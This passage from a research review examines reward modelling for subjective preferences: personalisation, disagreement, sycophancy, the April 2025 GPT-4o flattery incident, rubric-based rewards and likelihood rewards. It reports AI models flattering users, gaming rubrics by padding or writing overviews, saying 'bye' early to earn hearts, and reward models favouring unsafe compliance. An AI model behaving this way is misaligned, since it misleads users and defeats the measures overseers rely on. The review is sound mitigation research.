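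They then tested whether personalising the weight for paragraphs would improve predictions. They fitted a general model to annotators who had rated few conversations. For each of the other annotators, they started from the general model's weight for paragraphs and adjusted it only as far as that person's choices supported, leaving the other weights unchanged. With 16 conversations per person, AUC on the person's remaining choices rose by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, selecting ones that differed clearly in format helped more than selecting at random.

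The gain is small, but the change was small too. The general model already predicts most annotators' preferences about lists, and many pairs don't differ in format. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a harmless preference from little data. There weren't enough rated conversations to estimate many weights at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fuller kind of personalisation could achieve.

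### Predicting the spread of opinion

A developer who knows nothing about the user can still train a reward model to recognise when opinions differ. The simplest way is to set the training target to the share of annotators who prefer answer A, so if three of five prefer it, the target is 0.6 instead of 1. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains LLM judges to predict the full distribution of people's judgments rather than a single correct verdict.

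A prediction that 60% of people will prefer A doesn't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 60% love A while 40% love B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore compares ordinary reward models with ones that predict a mean score and a spread for each response. The votes on a single pair can't determine both. If the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve, a mean of 0.25 with a spread of 1 gives A 60% of the votes, and so does a mean of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Estimating both requires further information, such as ratings of individual responses.

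A bell curve also has only one peak, so in the list-and-prose example it would place the typical user in the middle, where nobody is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each of several score levels, which allows a peak for each group. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model uses a small network that takes ten steps to turn random noise into a possible rating of the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, which can fall into separate clusters.

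They compared these ratings with those of HelpSteer2's annotators. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution every time. For correctness, the baseline did slightly better on two of three measures. The model's ratings formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that annotators had rated both high and low on helpfulness, but also for 38% of the responses on which annotators roughly agreed, so clusters are only a weak sign of real disagreement. The actual distributions are also rough, because each response had only three to five annotators.

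Knowing the spread of a reward model's scores helps most when the model can decline to judge. On one benchmark, setting aside the 30% of decisions with the most uncertain scores raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points. A developer could send the uncertain cases to people. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting a penalty for uncertain scores helped by less than half a point. Zhang and colleagues found that modelling rewards as distributions improved the AUC for distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed about by 0.16. When disagreement is likely, a chat model could ask the user a question or offer both formats, but it can't determine from the distribution alone which group the user belongs to.

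### Should reward models be personalised?

The case for personalisation is strongest when people differ over things like lists and prose. A chat model trained on the pooled votes in Community Alignment would keep giving lists to the 18% who prefer paragraphs. Giving those people paragraphs wouldn't make the answers worse for anyone else. If the preference is stored as a written criterion, users can also read, correct and delete it, which they can't easily do with weights inferred from their votes.

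The case against personalisation is strongest when people's preferences reflect their beliefs. In Community Alignment, annotators' reactions to sustainability and to spiritual reflections varied significantly with their politics. If a reward model learned these preferences for each person, a chat model trained with it could learn to mention environmental harm only to people who already care about it. Movva and colleagues call this the risk of an echo chamber and propose personalising only features that a developer has judged to be safe, such as formatting. They don't measure whether personalised models narrow what people read. It also isn't always clear which features are safe. A preference for short answers seems harmless, but it could lead the model to leave out evidence against the user's view.

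Personalisation can also fit differences that aren't preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive. Both would be consistent, and a personal reward model would fit the difference as if it were taste, when it would be better to ask a clearer question. If a person's ratings are unstable, a personal model fits the noise, and this risk is greatest when each user has cast only a few votes. A developer could guard against it by repeating some comparisons days later and personalising only the features on which the user's choices stay the same.

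## Which unwanted preferences remain in subjective data?

An answer key can show when people have voted for a wrong answer to a sum, but a subjectivity filter removes the sums and leaves requests that have no answer key. If people consistently favor something the developer doesn't want, such as flattery, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward it too. Its accuracy on held-out choices won't reveal the problem, because people favored flattery in those choices as well.

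### Refusals, doubt and irrelevant advice

On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, with length held constant. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had refused a toxic request, and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters almost always picked the response that complied, so the effect reflects more than a reasonable dislike of needless refusals. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points, and this effect didn't change when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal.

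The researchers then trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. The safety score rose to 46.2%, while the scores for mathematics, instruction following and the other parts stayed within the margin of error. The new safety score is still poor, but the increase shows that a fairly small group of votes had done a lot of harm.

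HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older collection, has a different problem. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question gained 7. It is reasonable to prefer a useful answer to an evasive one, but a reward model can also fit these labels by scoring confidence highly everywhere, even when nobody knows the answer.

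Community Alignment's penalty for mentioning sustainability, described earlier, carries a similar risk, because the labels don't record why a response lost. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

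Developers often combine several preference datasets. To see whether the datasets agree, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare the responses in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets on 12 general features. Several features made a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. The last row of the table comes from their separate analyses of each dataset.

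| Feature of the response | Helps in | Hurts in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Complying with a harmful request | LMArena | HH-RLHF |

A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that jokes suit some requests and not others. The prompt won't help when two datasets have opposite labels for similar requests. The labels then partly cancel, and the larger dataset has more influence. A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF may therefore be deciding how the chat model treats harmful requests by choosing how many pairs to take from each.

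### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

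OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift. Neither post compares models trained with and without the clicks, so it isn't clear how much of the problem they caused.

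Before release, the update did well in the company's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But the company judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn those clicks would tend to do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

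OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its earlier post, OpenAI had said it would weight feedback heavily towards long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities.

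### Do people's choices reward flattery?

Experiments published since then show that people can like flattery that affects them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chat model that either affirmed them excessively or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

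Some of those participants may have been in the right. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Sycophantic replies had larger effects there, raising participants' belief that they were right by 43% to 62% and lowering their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. Votes from these people would accurately record what they liked but would still train a reward model to favour bad advice.

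Existing preference datasets show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses validated users' claims.

| Dataset | Preferred response validates more | Equally | Less | Win rate of the more validating response, ties in validation excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
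| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Cases where the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter are a better test. In those cases, LMArena users preferred the more validating response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where the less validating response was preferred slightly more often. The researchers suggest that how each project collects choices affects the results. LMArena's visitors pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

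Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference data are the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using versions saved after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. For OLMo 3, the score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in a later stage that used verifiable rewards.

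This is good evidence that preferences aren't to blame for all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the developers of these open models trained them directly on preference pairs rather than repeatedly optimising them against a learned score, which can amplify a small bias.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 59% of the time annotators prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it. A Bradley-Terry model fits this by scoring agreement higher by ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. The model learns this gap only from pairs with one response of each kind, since two responses that both agree with the user can't be used to measure whether people prefer agreement to correction.

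Suppose the starting policy model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by a factor, as in the earlier example of lists and prose. Here the factor is exp(0.36/β), where β is the penalty weight.

| Weight of the penalty, β | Odds multiplied by | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 26% |
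| 0.5 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 90% |

The annotators were fairly evenly split, but a policy model trained with a light penalty agrees with the false belief nine times out of ten. Best-of-N selection has the same effect. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, the user gets an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N responses agrees. This happens 59% of the time with four responses and 97% with sixteen.

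Real scores vary within each kind of response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule that covers this case. In the notation used here, it is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agreeing) / M(correcting)

where M is the average of exp(score/β) over the responses of that kind that the starting model would write. The exponential gives unusually high scores far more weight than they have in an ordinary average.

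For example, suppose every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing responses, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 scores 3, perhaps because it is especially warm. Corrections score much higher on average. With β = 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 15%. With β = 0.5, the rate rises to 32%. With β = 0.2, it exceeds 99%, and almost all the agreeing responses are in the rare style that scores 3. The same reward can therefore improve a model under light training but make it worse under heavier training. Something similar may explain why Beam's ratings rose at first and then collapsed.

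Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made sycophantic agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Testing the theory on subjective requests would be harder, because it is often unclear which beliefs are false.

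Training with LLM judges can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They had a language model write grading instructions for each value and for its opposite. The instructions for social harmony, for instance, rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions. The gap in unwarranted agreement between the two groups of models grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The final gap is small, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

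### When the reward is a heart

The clearest example from a real product comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a chat message with a heart, which users did for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers combined this score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weights for the heart score.

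| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The policy model learned to say goodbye early. At the highest weight, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

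The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. If another 2.1% of messages became twice as likely to earn a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users presumably enjoyed that tone, but the helpfulness score fell at the same time.

The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, as training on LMArena votes would lead it to do. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

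### Relabelling, controls and fresh labels

Relabelling works best when a developer can describe the unwanted preference and find the pairs that express it, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals. Its main risk is overcorrection, as with the harmless requests in *WildReward*. Movva and colleagues don't give a separate result for harmless requests.

A developer can also control for a feature instead of changing labels. Han and colleagues made sure that their reward model's scores correlated little with length, and the average length of responses changed by no more than 2% during training. But this did nothing about cheerfulness or goodbyes, which nobody had thought to control for. Controlling for length can also remove something people want, since they sometimes prefer a longer answer for the useful information it adds.

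To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the simplest example above, this penalty equals the score gap of 0.36. The method needs a detector for agreement, which the policy model might learn to evade. It also needs a way to tell which beliefs are false, which nobody can supply for many subjective requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the pairs before training. This also requires knowing which claims are valid.

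New labels can catch problems that nobody predicted, but only if the labelled responses include ones that show those problems. If a reward model greatly overrates one response in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 typical responses has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. But a policy model trained against that reward model may produce such responses constantly.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) therefore collect labels on responses from a model already optimised against the flawed reward, with extra weight on its less likely responses. They use the labels to correct the reward and then train the original model again. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, this reduced exploitation of the reward, while labelling the original model's responses did not. This method takes less labelling than repeated rounds like those used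 for Beam, but it may miss flaws that only appear after the second training run.

### Whose preferences should count?

Relabelling overrides people's stated preferences. Han and colleagues object to this kind of control more generally, arguing that when annotators follow researchers' guidelines, the labels reflect what the researchers value, which may differ from what users want.

Some of the LMArena pairs support this objection. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate her companions, and one model wrote it while the other declined. Published fiction contains plenty of such scenes, and preferring the story doesn't make someone dangerous. Other users asked for sexual material that many companies would never produce. Flipping the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusals treats all these votes the same way.

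A vote shows only which answer one person preferred at that moment. It can't settle whether a company should help with a crime, because the victim didn't vote. It also doesn't show that the answer was good for the voter, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues make clear. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for well-being and says that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests.

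Measuring over a longer period won't necessarily solve this. Meta's new users were more likely to stay active in their second week if they had given more hearts on their first day, but in the experiments, people were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic model. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to gain from the engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risk.

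The case for overruling votes is therefore strongest when an answer could harm other people, and weakest when the developer merely finds a story distasteful. Misleading advice falls in between. A developer could ask users weeks later whether the advice had helped, and use their answers to correct the labels.

Whether to train or rank models on flipped labels also depends on what the data is for. A company can reasonably train its model on them, since it is responsible for what the model does, but readers take a public leaderboard as a record of what users preferred. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to turn an even match into an expected win rate of 66%. A leaderboard that makes such a correction should publish the original ranking beside it.

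## Can subjective quality be broken into checkable items?

A vote shows which response won but not why, so a reward model trained on votes can't distinguish whether people liked the advice or the flattery around it. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by listing what a good answer should do and having a judge check each item separately. If the list covers what people want, researchers can partly check the quality of advice and need fewer votes on whole responses.

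### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, usually with a weight for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training prompt its own rubric. A language model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 items and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The reward is

reward = total weight of the satisfied items / total weight of all items

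Essential rubric items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response satisfies a pitfall item by avoiding the mistake it describes. A verifier for a sum is the simplest kind of rubric because its only item is that the answer matches the key.

Suppose a user lent a friend $300 six months ago, has heard nothing since, and asks how to bring up the loan without damaging the friendship. An invented rubric for this request might look like this.

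| Item | Label | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wording that the user could send | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises raising the matter in private | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests repayment in parts | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that the friend may have forgotten | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't suggest pressure through other people | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

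Response A scores 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 and response B scores 1. But many users would choose A if it were a short, warm message they could send without editing and B's message were impersonal and formal.

An item such as "the message sounds friendly" requires the judge to make the kind of holistic judgment that the rubric was meant to replace. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" as a faulty item for this reason, and accepts "Uses a greeting and sign-off". A judge can reliably check for a greeting, but a greeting doesn't make a message friendly, since a letter from a bank can have one too.

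### What rubrics and checklists achieved in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
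| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer, which raised the score by almost eight points without a rubric. Adding the rubric raised it by another four. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole list before giving one overall score, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up weights. A fixed list of generic items, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The weights mattered little. In a separate test, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls did not change it.

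HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, which gives this method some advantage. But Gunjal and colleagues also found relative gains of up to 7% over the 1-to-10 rating on multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key. Both results come from medicine and science, where much of a good answer is factual.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers more everyday requests, 130,000 of them from WildChat. Small models answered each request. A larger model read their answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned the list into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100. Questions written this way worked better than questions extracted from the request alone.

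For each question, a judge scored a response from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 of these scores. If a program could check the answer exactly, such as whether the text contains a given word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher weighted total as preferred. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the chat model directly on those.

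| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that improved scores on all five benchmarks, including IFEval. They did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response obeys detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests and come closer to measuring general preference. The reward model did slightly better than checklists on one of these two and far better on the other. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because its results support checklists for requests with many explicit requirements but not for requests where the user mainly wants a good response.

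### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback; Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took the items from people's written comments. The data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project and contain 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. More than 7,000 annotators contributed.

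The language model DeepSeek-V3 read each comment and extracted principles, each with a verdict. From a comment saying that some code solved the problem but lacked inline comments, it might extract "includes inline comments: no". It had to quote the words that supported each verdict, and the researchers discarded a principle if the quotation didn't resemble anything in the comment. They also dropped the 13.8% of verdicts that were "partially", because it was unclear how fully those responses met the principle.

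The next filter, which removed far more, kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar, measured by text embeddings. This cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, and merging the annotators' versions left 33,000. The most common themes were clarity, accuracy and relevance. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

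The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A user can change what the model rewards by supplying a different principle, like the written criteria described earlier for users with different tastes.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
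|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, same prompts and responses | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principles, chosen to suit each category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Principles, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | not reported |

In the last row, the model beat the Bradley-Terry model on JudgeBench by 7.4 points when the researchers chose a principle for each category of question, but by only 2.0 when they used one principle throughout. Most of the advantage therefore depends on someone knowing which quality matters for each category.

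RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities, such as clarity and the absence of repetition. It contains 487 pairs on which three annotators agreed unanimously. A Bradley-Terry model gets 89.5% of them right without being given the principle to judge by, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a model can follow one. A generative reward model scored 81.4 on JudgeBench, but its 83.8 on PrincipleBench was lower than the Bradley-Terry model's score. Wang and colleagues suspect that its starting model had learned to reason mainly about correctness.

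Training Qwen3-32B with the generative version raised its score on the newer version of Arena-Hard from 44.0 to 55.6 and its creative score on WildBench from 68.6 to 71.7. The same model wasn't trained with a Bradley-Terry reward for comparison, so the principles may not be the cause of these gains.

### Taste or only competence?

RLBFF's strictest filter removes any principle that only one annotator cared about. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes much of what people mean by taste. The remaining principles mostly measure competence, such as whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete and on topic. Checking them can rule out a bad answer but may not show which of two good answers is better.

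Several researchers argue that no checklist could do better. *QUIET* (2026), a benchmark for creative writing, objects to adding up separate scores because the parts of a story affect each other. For example, a joke can improve a warm message about a debt but ruin a cold one. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) adds that rubric writers choose their items in advance, but good creative work may succeed in ways they never imagined.

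Both objections have partial answers. A judge that reads all the items and then gives one score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, doesn't have to treat them as separate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes methods that write new items during training by comparing the policy model's latest responses, so a quality that nobody foresaw can enter the rubric once a response shows it. *QUIET* itself concedes that rubrics suit highly standardised tasks.

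*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of lists and holistic votes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by its instructions. Practising attorneys scored some of the work against expert-written rubrics and compared other pieces in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time.

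The gap was much smaller for single judgments. Individual comparisons favoured the intended winner 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. Each task had about 51 comparisons, enough that combining them turned a moderate edge into a nearly perfect ranking.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, replies that changing the instructions probably made a piece better or worse in every respect at once, which suits a holistic judgment. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is designed to catch that. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either. In other work that the review covers, a judge given the rubric to compare two exam answers did as well as one that scored each answer against it, so comparison and rubrics can work together.

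Taste can also be consistent even when its criteria are hard to list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) discusses a method from psychology that counts a work as creative to the extent that experts independently agree it is. In 2004, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found "extremely high" agreement among experts on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. But experts can also miss quality. In 1975, the publisher Houghton Mifflin received a retyped copy of a National Book Award-winning novel under another name and rejected it.

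So far, rubrics haven't captured this shared taste well. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn, each to help the other predict people's preferences, but no model in its comparison did well on the creative-writing pairs from *Beyond Correctness*.

A reasonable compromise is to sort the qualities of a response, rather than whole requests, into checkable and subjective ones. *Ending AI Slop* (Castello Branco, 2026) gives the example of a web page for a company with a defined brand. A program or a judge can check the colours, spacing and typefaces against the brand's specification. People judge whether the page has style, and their disagreements stay in the data. Castello Branco, who founded a company that sells such expert judgments, proposes the scheme without giving training results.

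### Who chooses the items?

In the example of the unpaid debt, one rubric author might add an important item that rewards suggesting the user let the money go, while another might list that suggestion as a pitfall. A response that satisfies the original five items and makes the suggestion would score 1 under the first rubric and 3.9 / 4.8 = 0.81 under the second. Both scores look objective, but the difference comes from the authors' opinions about money and friendship.

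When a language model writes the items, the reward misses whatever the model leaves out. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of leading judges by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs. The model-written rubrics had focused on format and length and neglected whether a request was feasible or safe. In another experiment in the survey, carelessly generated rubrics made GPT-4o less accurate on JudgeBench than it was with no rubric, lowering its accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

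The HealthBench results seem to contradict this, because rubrics from a model did as well as physicians' rubrics. But that model had a good reference answer to work from, which already contained much of the expertise. Most subjective requests have no reference answer that everybody would accept.

Human experts can also choose poor criteria. The survey describes a business application in which some of the experts' criteria predicted sales well and others hardly at all. The weak criteria made the total score less predictive, even though annotators could agree on how to apply them. RLBFF lets users supply the principle themselves, but they may not know what they want until they see two answers.

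### Passing the items without a better answer

A policy model trained on a rubric learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In early tests for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the policy model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring responses to address the request directly, omit unnecessary material and use a suitable tone.

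Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking in medicine and science. They had three stronger models recheck the results to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medicine, all three models rejected 39% of the rubric items it newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

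Both judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of an item, seemed to imply something it never stated, or covered roughly the right topic. Splitting compound items would prevent some of these mistakes. These results also cast doubt on part of the gain in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the models and to grade them in the main HealthBench comparison.

Better judges didn't fix gaps in the rubric. The three stronger models compared responses from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

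The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. After training, responses were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and language models made all the judgments, so users might mind the extra length less than the models did.

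Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect when training has stopped helping, which takes little compute. They compare how likely the policy model is to write certain responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. While training works, the two probabilities move closer together. When they stop converging, the model is probably no longer improving, even if its reward keeps rising. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges rated the model best.

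Researchers have since proposed three ways to make rubrics harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of items at every step, so the policy model can't keep optimising against the same list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights the items during training in response to the policy model's errors.

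The first method can't add a missing item. If 90% of the rubric's weight rewards inclusion, a random selection of its items will on average reward inclusion just as heavily. The other two methods could correct that imbalance if the model revising the rubric identifies rambling or cold advice as a fault. For matters of taste, that again requires information about what people want.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

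A developer with a good reference answer could train a model without a list of checkable items, a judge or a verifier. The policy model writes its reasoning, and the training program calculates how likely the model would then be to write the reference answer. The program gives a higher reward to reasoning that makes that answer more likely.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions in February 2026. The two main ones are

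probability reward = P(reference answer, given the prompt and reasoning)

log-probability reward = log P(reference answer, given the prompt and reasoning)

The logarithm makes a great difference for long answers. Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3. The probability of the whole answer is 0.3^100, or about 5 × 10^−53. Raising each token's probability to 0.31 still leaves the total below 10^−50, so a reward equal to the probability is practically zero in both cases. The log-probability rises from −120.4 to −117.1, a difference that training can use.

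The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the reference answer without any reasoning.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
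|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Probability reward | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Average probability per token | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log-probability reward | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

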